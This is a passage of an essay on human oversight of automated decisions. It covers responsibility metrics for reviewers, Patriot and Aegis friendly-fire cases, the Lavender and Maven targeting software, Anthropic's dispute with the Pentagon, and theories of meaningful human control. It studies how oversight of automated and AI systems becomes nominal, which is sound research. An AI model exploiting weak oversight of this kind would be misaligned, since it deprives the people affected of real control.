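where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that act. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so *N* is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each supporter has 1/6. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), this broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

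This measure gives full weight to the rare decisive veto. An operator who alone stops a deletion scores 1, even if they agreed with the software on the other 9,999 proposals. If three reviewers all veto the same item and one veto would have been enough, each scores 1/3. All six supporters in the close vote score 1, so the scores aren't shares of a total.

Responsibility scores also depend on what the investigator thinks could have been different. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes two voters on the winning side, one with 8 votes and one with 3. The voter with 3 votes scores 1/2 if the other could have split the 8 votes evenly, but 0 if the 8 votes must stay together, because the 3 votes could then never have been decisive. An operator whose decision window was too short for any veto similarly scores 0 if the investigator treats the window as fixed, but 1/2 if the company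 could have made it longer.

An operator's silence is harder to score under a veto rule. If the operator had time to veto, doing so would have changed the outcome, so the formula gives their silence a score of 1, the same as pressing "approve" under a consent rule. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) disagree. They describe an approval as a gate that the decision must pass through, and a veto as a switch that can redirect a process already running. On their view, an operator who watches without intervening makes no causal difference to that item, because it would have run anyway. The formula compares silence with a veto, whereas Baum and Laux compare it with having no operator. They still see value in the watching, since the operator would have stopped a bad item, but this is true only if the operator can recognise bad items, which the catch rate measures.

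Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what the person knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, yet each has degree of blame 1/10. Similarly, an operator who approves an item with a 3% chance of causing harm has a degree of blame of 3%, even if the harm occurs. The figure would be higher if the operator should have known that this item was riskier than most. Chockler and Halpern expect lawyers to argue over what the person should have known.

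### What an auditor should report

Each of these measures can mislead on its own, so for routine oversight an auditor should report the causal share together with the catch rate and the share of vetoes (any attempts to overrule a proposal) that arrive in time. The table shows four reviewers of the same balanced queue, in which the software is wrong 3% of the time.

| Reviewer | Causal share | Catch rate | Vetoes in time |
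|---|---|---|---|
| Overrules 3% at random | 19% | 3% | 100% |
| Stops every mistake | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| Spots every mistake, usually too late | 2.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Answers promptly but spots few mistakes | 2.4% | 8% | 100% |

The catch rate distinguishes the excellent reviewer from the random one. The share of vetoes that arrive in time shows why the other two have the same low catch rate. One needs a longer decision window, while the other needs better information or fewer items to review.

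The three figures require different records. For the causal share, the log must include the actions the software allowed as well as those it queued. The catch rate requires cases with known answers, such as planted items. To find out how many vetoes arrive in time, the company has to record button presses after the deadline, which a system might otherwise discard because they have no effect.

Small samples are a problem for all three. If an operator overrules 3 of 100 balanced proposals, the true override rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 8.5%, which corresponds to a causal share between 5% and 42%. The auditor should report such a range and break the figures down by shift and workload.

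A company shouldn't set a target for the causal share, because reviewers could meet it by overruling good proposals. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as reducing the frequency and severity of harm, including harm that the human intervention itself causes. When the software is very accurate, a good reviewer may have a causal share close to zero, which is acceptable if the company doesn't present the reviewer as the person who made the decisions.

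Auditors can check whether an operator has enough control over the outcome before anything goes wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends assigning responsibility only to someone who has the authority to halt an action, access to the relevant information, the tools to change what happens, and enough time to use them. If the operator lacks any of these, the company can move the responsibility to someone who has them all.

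## Air defence and AI targeting

Air-defence crews have worked with overrides prepared in advance for more than 40 years. Their software predicts that something on the radar is about to hit a ship, base or city, plans an interception and readies a weapon. A setting on the console determines whether a person must approve before the weapon fires. Armed forces now also use software that queues targets for attack, where the deadline usually depends on how fast commanders want to attack rather than on an incoming missile.

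### Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot (a consent rule). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement (a veto rule). The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

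Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting Soviet nuclear warheads at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the software is more likely to misidentify objects. Early studies that Hawley worked on advised against using automatic mode for aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step.

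Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, gives crews more options than the two modes Inagaki describes. Crews can write rules in advance for how the ship should treat an object, based on its speed, height and course. In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares the engagement and a sailor has to fire. In Auto-Special mode, the ship fires by itself at anything that matches the rules.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used one against a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers that distance in about 6 seconds, and the gun needs part of that time to hit the missile.

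| System and mode | If the crew does nothing | What the crew can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | No shot | Authorise the shot, then abort the missile in flight |
| Patriot, automatic | It fires | Halt the engagement, or abort the missile in flight |
| Aegis, semi-automatic | No shot | Fire |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | It fires at anything matching the ship's rules | Order the system to hold fire, or block all launches with a switch |
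| Phalanx, manual | No shot | Fire when the gun recommends it |
| Phalanx, automatic | It fires | Order the gun to hold fire |

Crews have made fatal mistakes under a consent rule too. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Its Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but sailors reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain authorised the shot. In February 1991, by contrast, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, reflective material that confuses radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

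### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the display showed it heading straight for the crew. They sent an electronic query asking it to identify itself, got no answer, and fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

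The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several reasons for the mistake. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, so it was broad enough to include a Tornado descending to land. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could have used a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

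The crew had about a minute to decide, far longer than the 2.5 seconds in the example of the 200 agents. More time would have helped only if it had brought better evidence, which it might have done here. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real, and they had been trained to engage early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

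### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot commanders wanted another check before each shot. They effectively added a consent rule to the existing veto rule by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. The officer directing the battalion's engagements gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare for a possible shot, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

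Patriot could fire only after a person acted, and the person who acted did not intend to fire. The rule for what counted as consent had changed during the war, and the system gave the officer no separate chance to confirm the shot. Ruff and Calhoun observed the same kind of confusion, with much less serious consequences, among operators whose tasks had different levels of automation.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair. The board knew by then that the ballistic missile did not exist, while the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. White's father, a former combat pilot, said in a December 2004 news report preserved by the AI Incident Database that he did not hold the young crew members personally responsible. The abort control gave the board a reason to blame the officer, even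 though it was only a last chance to correct a shot the officer had not meant to order.

### Two wrong shots in eleven

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. The board also described a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

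Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so about one mission in 20,000 ended this way. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, so a tiny error rate per flight was enough to make errors a large share of the engagements. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the error rate per flight, but a crew deciding whether to fire needs to know what share of the objects the software classifies as missiles really are missiles.

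With only 11 shots, the true share of wrongful ones could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. The 11 also exclude any shots that crews stopped. But if the queue did contain nine real missiles for every two friendly aircraft, the cost formula would favour a veto rule as long as a wrongful shot was less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. Commanders who feared chemical warheads, as the coalition did, could reasonably have accepted that trade-off, though pilots flying overhead might have disagreed.

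The Defense Science Board judged that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not Iraq, where nine missiles arrived in 30 days. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

### What Hawley had warned about

Hawley was not surprised by the shootings. In 1992 he had written a paper for the Army's air defenders on what goes wrong when people supervise automation. A senior warrant officer who read it after the war told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

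Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but the Army did not teach this to operators. After the 1991 war, it shortened training and put less experienced soldiers on the consoles. Units taught crews to react quickly and trust the system "without question", and practised fixed drills rather than unusual cases. The Army's own inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley therefore traces the operators' automation bias to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

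US rules required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot, but nobody clearly defined the term. Hawley writes that, in practice, officials could consider the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the console. He argues that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system effectively fully automatic. He is no longer sure what training would be adequate, because people are so bad at staying alert for a rare event.

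During the war the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its specific approval for each shot. Approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. The rule protected aircraft but, in Hawley's view, took Patriot out of the fight. The units did not fire again in that war, and luckily no more missiles came. After the war the Army accepted that the system could be wrong and taught crews to question its classifications. Hawley reports that the Army did not lengthen training by much, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

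Friendly-fire accidents still happen with more modern systems. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic.

### How minimal control became normal

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study international relations, argued in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that air defence has set a poor precedent for autonomous weapons. Over several decades, armed forces gave one task after another to software and left operators to supervise. Each step looked like a technical improvement, so there was little public debate about how much control a person should keep. By the time governments began discussing autonomous weapons, giving a person a few seconds to approve or cancel a shot already counted as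 acceptable human control.

Bode and Watts say operators need to understand how the system works and the situation around them, and be able to question the software's output. In the accidents they studied, operators lacked at least one of these. Accidents are not a fair sample of how crews perform, since nobody investigates the thousands of hours in which an operator correctly does nothing. But the argument is about which practices governments came to regard as normal and doesn't depend on how often crews fail. Hawley's "warm body" is good evidence for it from inside the Army.

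The military reply is that people cannot stop a missile salvo without automation. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *47 Seconds From Hell* describes a proposal by analysts Clark and Gunzinger for ships to engage most incoming missiles 10 to 40 nautical miles away. A supersonic missile can cross that distance in under a minute. Clark and Gunzinger accept that their proposal would "turn over decision making to machines", but argue that the present approach, which relies on long-range interceptors and leaves time for several attempts, would fail against a massive barrage.

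A crew may not have time to assess every missile in a large attack, which supports the case for automatic operation. If 20 missiles are 40 seconds away and each takes 5 seconds to assess, the crew can assess only eight before the missiles arrive. Hawley agrees that automatic operation is necessary in such an attack, and warns that operators who trust the software too little could also cause a disaster.

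This justifies automatic fire during a salvo, but not leaving the system in automatic mode for weeks under skies full of friendly aircraft. The most important human decision is therefore when to switch modes, and people usually have more than a few seconds to make it. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's design is that its automatic mode was almost all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. Aegis lets a crew write rules that confine automatic fire to objects that behave like an incoming missile, though the crew still has to write them well.

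### Lavender

When software queues targets for attack, people must do more than decide whether an object is hostile. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) explains that somebody must also match the target with a weapon, estimate the risk to civilians and have the authority to accept it. In deliberate targeting, planners find the target in advance and may have days or weeks to work on it, while dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations. The software is a decision-support system because it recommends and a person formally approves, so on paper it runs under a consent rule.

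In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an account of Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 of them. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and said "I had zero added-value as a human".

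Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If one in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. A reviewer who checked only that each target was male would catch the women among them but approve nearly all the men. Such a reviewer has a causal share close to zero in the decision, even though every approval is in a person's name.

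The Israeli army denied the account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law.

The army's description of the software and the officers' description of how people used it could both be partly true, because busy officers may have treated a tool meant only to sort information as a list of targets. Settling the matter would require the army's records of how long each review lasted, what the reviewer opened and how often reviewers rejected a target. The officers' testimony is detailed but anonymous, and other units may have checked more carefully. If even some units spent only 20 seconds on each review, their reviewers could not have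 carried out the independent examination that the army says it required.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The US equivalent is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources in one program, where staff can manage targets and automate parts of the work. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a campaign of strikes on Iran. Tollast and colleagues cite reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, followed by hundreds a day for five weeks.

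Nine hundred strikes in 12 hours is an average of one every 48 seconds. Reviewers could have spent longer than that on a target, because planners had drawn on decades of data, many people work in parallel, and staff may have examined some of the targets months earlier. Approving a target in advance carries a different risk, because the approval can be correct when someone gives it but wrong by the time of the strike.

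Something like this seems to have happened in the southern town of Minab, where a strike on the first day hit a girls' school and reportedly killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. Officers had used out-of-date intelligence about the site, which was once part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Tollast and colleagues, writing in August, note that the strike has been blamed on human error.

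*Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by the British campaign group Drone Wars, cites officials who told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI. This doesn't establish that Maven proposed the school as a target. The software may have ranked the school, or only displayed an old entry that people had put on the list. Calling the bombing "human error" doesn't rule out a role for the software either, since a reviewer who accepts an outdated record because it appears in a trusted program has made a human error and shown automation bias.

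Tollast and colleagues also find it hard to separate the civilian deaths in Iran from the Pentagon's earlier decision to cut the offices that worked on protecting civilians. A target that looks correct in the software may need review by someone outside the targeting team who has current information and time to object.

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that "human review may have missed". These checks could help, particularly if they compare the file with recent images of the site. If they only search the same old records for contradictions, they may miss the same errors as the reviewers. Reviewers who know that the software will check again also have another reason to approve targets quickly.

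At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of military targeting decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain is building its own network, the Digital Targeting Web, which will connect sensors, the people and software that make decisions, and weapons across all its armed forces. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science office, the government announced £1 billion for it in 2025, with the first parts due in 2026. Rozouvan, in *UK DIP 2026*, reports a further £1.8 billion in June 2026.

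POST describes the network as decision support for human operators. In one of its examples, a ship detects drones heading for a British base, and people at a headquarters confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot them down. In another, the system matches an enemy tank to the best nearby weapon, but POST doesn't say who decides to fire.

In slides from an industry event in March 2026, the defence ministry described the balance differently. Tollast and colleagues quote one of the project's principles as "automation by default, human by exception". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which reported on the slides in November, gives the first word as "autonomous". In its published *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), the UK government uses a milder version, "Assume automation; prove trust", and asks suppliers to design for operations at machine speed and to keep records that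 nobody can alter.

The slogan could mean that strikes go ahead unless somebody objects, as under a veto rule. It could equally mean that software passes data along by default and people handle the unusual cases, which would be much less controversial. The answer will depend on which steps the ministry automates. Tollast and colleagues found that people who will work with the system often don't know how their roles will change. Tollast and colleagues also describe one possible use in which a drone inspects a target found by a satellite and sends the coordinates straight to an artillery unit, with no human involved.

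Another principle on the slides is that legal, ethical and security checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards inherently slow a process down, as friction slows a moving object. That is true of a lawyer reading a file, but less true of some other checks. Software can compare a target with a list of protected sites almost instantly, and a commander who trusts that comparison may act sooner. The principle becomes dangerous when a check can't be both quick and thorough, because following it then means giving up thoroughness.

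Faster targeting may also change which human decides. British ministers and senior officers became used to approving sensitive strikes themselves during counter-terrorism campaigns, when there might be one planned operation every few weeks. With hundreds of strikes a day and unreliable communications, that authority would pass to mid-level or junior commanders. Ministers would then answer publicly for strikes they had controlled only through limits set beforehand.

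### Arguments about speed

Supporters of faster targeting say that the side which makes more good decisions sooner will win. They add that delay also leads to deaths, for example when an artillery battery escapes during a legal review and fires again. Several practitioners told Tollast and colleagues that Britain's enemies don't feel bound by the same rules, so slowing British operations for legal and ethical checks would be an unacceptable risk. There is also a humanitarian argument that software could in principle identify targets more reliably and estimate civilian harm better, because it can examine far more data about each target than a tired analyst.

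Many legal and humanitarian experts answer that a faster decision leaves less time for a proper review, whoever makes it. They are also wary of the promised accuracy. Tollast and colleagues agree that this accuracy is still hard to achieve, and say that there is little detailed public data on whether forces carried out all the necessary checks in recent operations. An enemy could also exploit haste by using false radio and radar signals to draw expensive missiles onto empty fields. A force that strikes whatever it finds first may neglect the railways and depots that matter more.

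Soldiers who prefer human judgement don't claim that it is reliable. Ramos argues for it in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) with an account that begins 20 hours into a Ranger platoon's firefight in Afghanistan. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) opens with the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American nuclear missiles and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Three weeks earlier, a human decision had also led the Soviet military to shoot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into its airspace, killing 269 people. Petrov had some minutes to think and a reason for doubt, since a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. Reviewers who get 20 seconds and a single recommendation lack both the time to think and a reason to doubt what they are shown.

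The time reviewers get depends partly on the number of staff. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. At 20 seconds each, two people could review them all. At 5 minutes each, the work would take 250 hours, or about 31 people on eight-hour shifts, which is a small number for an army. For targets on a list, commanders therefore choose whether to limit reviews to 20 seconds, and software meant to reduce the number of targeting staff makes them more likely to do so. More staff would not help with an incoming missile, because there is little time to respond.

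The practitioners' strongest argument concerns moving targets, so it applies poorly to buildings such as the school in Minab. Tollast and colleagues add that neither the Gaza war nor the Iran campaign had produced a strategic victory by the time they wrote, despite targeting of historic speed and scale. This weakens the claim that speed alone wins wars, though it doesn't show that slower targeting would have done better.

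### The US directive and the dispute with Anthropic

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, so judgement can mean deciding when and where to switch a weapon on. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator can override.

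By this definition, Patriot and Phalanx in automatic mode are autonomous weapons. New autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The exemption doesn't cover weapons that choose people as targets, and it closely matches the military argument about salvos. Decision-support systems such as Maven mostly fall outside these reviews because a person selects the target, at least formally.

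In its new AI strategy of January 2026, the department told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using, wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give them up. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence but that current AI was not reliable enough for them, and he offered to work with the department to improve its reliability.

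The Pentagon said it would follow the law and its own policies, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Its spokesman said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court.

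Both sides therefore said they wanted people involved, but they disagreed about who should be able to enforce that. The Pentagon can change its own policy, whereas a contract would have given Anthropic a say. Anthropic's argument was about reliability, so it could lapse as models improve. Its exception was also narrow, covering only weapons that take people out of the process entirely. A person who approves each target after 20 seconds is still part of the process, and Anthropic did not object to its model supporting human targeting staff. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven had used Claude during the strikes on Iran.

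Britain has a policy of "meaningful human control" over military AI, and POST reports that the country does not currently use lethal autonomous weapons. "Meaningful human control" is a stronger commitment than the American "appropriate levels", but the government still has to decide what it means for each weapon.

### Drafting international rules

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

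The drafters will have to deal with Patriot and Phalanx, which many countries own or copy and none is likely to give up. They could exempt defences against missiles, as the US directive does, but limit where and for how long crews may leave them in automatic mode. They will also have to decide whether to cover software that only recommends targets. If the rules apply only to weapons that attack without a person's approval, an army could comply by having someone approve a target every 20 seconds.

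## Meaningful human control in philosophy and law

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over weapons, partly to rule out attacks in which a person takes part but controls very little, as when an officer approves a target every 20 seconds. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have since applied the phrase to medicine, self-driving cars and AI in general.

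Even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it requires, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. Campaigners have also used the phrase in different ways. According to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?*, an early paper used it as a test for which weapons to prohibit, while one of the early contributors later said it referred to processes and rules, not physical control.

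Much of the disagreement is about who must be in control, and when. Some accounts focus on the reviewer at the moment of release, and others on everyone who designed, configured or switched on the system.

### Informed action

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a person who sits in a room and, whenever a light bulb comes on, presses a button that fires a weapon. This is a consent rule, because the weapon never fires without a human action, but the person does not know what they are shooting at or why.

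Horowitz and Scharre conclude that operators must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether an attack is lawful. The weapon also needs proper testing, and its operators need proper training. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range can meet this standard even though all the information comes from computers, because the pilot understands the display and can decide not to fire.

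The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on autonomous weapons, had proposed a stricter standard that would require commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people who fired catapults had neither. They also accept automatic missile defences, which at least 30 countries had by 2015, because people set the rules, decide when to switch the system on and can switch it off. On their account, people can be in control under any of the three release rules.

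This keeps the definition close to how armed forces fight, but it also makes existing practice the standard, and Bode and Watts argue that in air defence that practice is the problem. The definition is still strict enough that the Patriot crews of 2003, who lacked both information and training, would not count as having meaningful control.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, begin with the example of a person who presses "fire" when a computer indicates it, without understanding why. They list four things that strengthen control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action, with a chance to intervene; and accountability. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention may come from another machine.

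Roff and Moyes add that a person must judge each individual attack with a weapon, because the law of war requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They say a weapon may not move on to a new attack without a new human order. Whether an officer can meet this requirement in advance depends on how much one attack can include. An officer can judge the shooting down of a whole salvo in advance and switch Patriot to automatic mode for ten minutes if that counts as one attack, but automatic mode never meets the requirement if every launch is a separate attack. Roff and Moyes accept that the law doesn't fix this boundary. They worry that armed forces will stretch the word "attack" until an officer's judgement covers places and times the officer knows little about.

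They also want it to be possible to identify people who failed to intervene and hold them to account. That would include a reviewer who let a countdown run out, but they say the organisations that produce such systems must also be accountable.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. The theory requires that the process leading to an action respond to reasons and that it be the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia may fail the first requirement, and a brainwashed person may fail the second. The paper extends the theory to processes that include machines.

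Their tracking condition is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. A system can give the right answer and still fail this condition. They describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A model that halts agents threatening live records should let an agent delete test data, but halt one that threatens live records somebody has saved in a folder named "test".

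Their tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. At the company with 200 agents, an engineer might know how often the model is wrong but assume the operator will answer for its errors, while the operator accepts that responsibility without knowing the error rate. Unless someone else meets both requirements, the system fails the condition, even if everyone does their own job well.

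The two conditions help distinguish the F-16 system, which responds to the terrain and which its pilots understand, from MCAS, which responded to a faulty sensor and was missing from the pilots' manual.

Tracing can be too easy to satisfy, though, because one well-informed designer who accepts responsibility is enough, even if the reviewer on duty is confused and overworked. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer some protection against this. They hold that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible. Before taking the job, for example, an operator could ask how long the countdowns last and how often the model is wrong.

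Meeting both conditions doesn't make an action right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is in control of it and is therefore to blame.

### What the reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the person doing the overseeing. They assume that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this only with four things:

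- causal power, meaning that some available action would make a relevant difference
- enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and choose that action
- self-control, meaning that they can decide on the action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly

The operator with a 2.5-second window may lack causal power. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to influence a system, such as a broken stop button, "pseudo-options", and note that an override available for a split second can also leave a person without causal power. Boredom threatens self-control, because almost anyone's mind will wander in a job where very little happens.

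Intentions can go wrong without malice. A manager who must find the best candidates and check the hiring software for unfairness has two goals that may conflict. A reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let doubtful items through to avoid justifying themselves.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are together what makes a person morally responsible, which gives them the formula

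effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

A well-meaning reviewer who could not oversee the system effectively was therefore not morally responsible for the result. A company that admits nobody could have done the job can't consistently blame the reviewer.

One exception is a drunk driver, who may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. Philosophers also call this "tracing", because responsibility goes back to an earlier choice. It would cover a reviewer who lost track of the agents by watching television, but not one who lost track because the company sent them 100 items an hour.

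People who oversee machines seem to notice when they have no real choice. In an experiment with a simulated drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than participants who had such a choice. This is evidence about how people feel, which can differ from how much control they have. But if a company gives its reviewers pseudo-options, they may also feel that the outcome has little to do with them.

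### Control set in advance

Other writers think it is a mistake to look for control at the moment of release. Mary Cummings, who co-wrote the missile and drone studies described earlier, is a former US Navy fighter pilot and a professor of robotics. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019), she calls instead for "meaningful human certification", in which people establish beforehand whether a weapon works well enough for a particular use. She argues that operators under time pressure, with too much information and lives at stake, are very far from having meaningful control.

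Cummings thinks existing weapons can reliably hit fixed, well-mapped targets, with errors only when a person enters the wrong information. In 2019 she did not think autonomous weapons were ready for changing environments. Certification suits a pre-staged override well when the situation is narrow and testable, as with an aircraft about to hit the ground. But it depends on the quality of the tests and the information behind it. Regulators had certified the 737 MAX with MCAS on board, for example. The strike on the school in Minab seems to have hit a fixed, mapped target based on out-of-date information, which certifying the weapon would not have corrected.

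In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do. If their objection is right, no performance test could be enough to justify using these weapons. A supporter of certification would answer that reducing wrongful deaths matters more than who makes the decision. More testing can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the tests should be for.

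The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues in *Ethics and Information Technology* that the best-known calls for meaningful human control often fail to specify what it would look like in practice. Some versions amount to an unstated ban. Requiring a person to directly control every attack would rule out many anti-missile defences, even though few people object to them.

Wood thinks people can control a weapon through limits they set before launching it. For example, an anti-tank weapon may distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, send it only at night, and program it to switch off after an hour. Nobody can intervene after launch, but someone who understands the weapon has already excluded most of the bad outcomes. Wood calls such a weapon a "will-extending" system.

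Users of a "will-offloading" system let it form their judgement for them. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets. People see the recommendation first and tend to defer to it, so they may control very little even if they approve every strike. A consent rule can therefore leave people with less control than automatic release. The experiments on automation bias support this possibility, but Wood is comparing a careful commander with a careless reviewer. A commander could also accept the software's suggested area and time limits without thinking, and a reviewer with good independent evidence could use a recommendation well.

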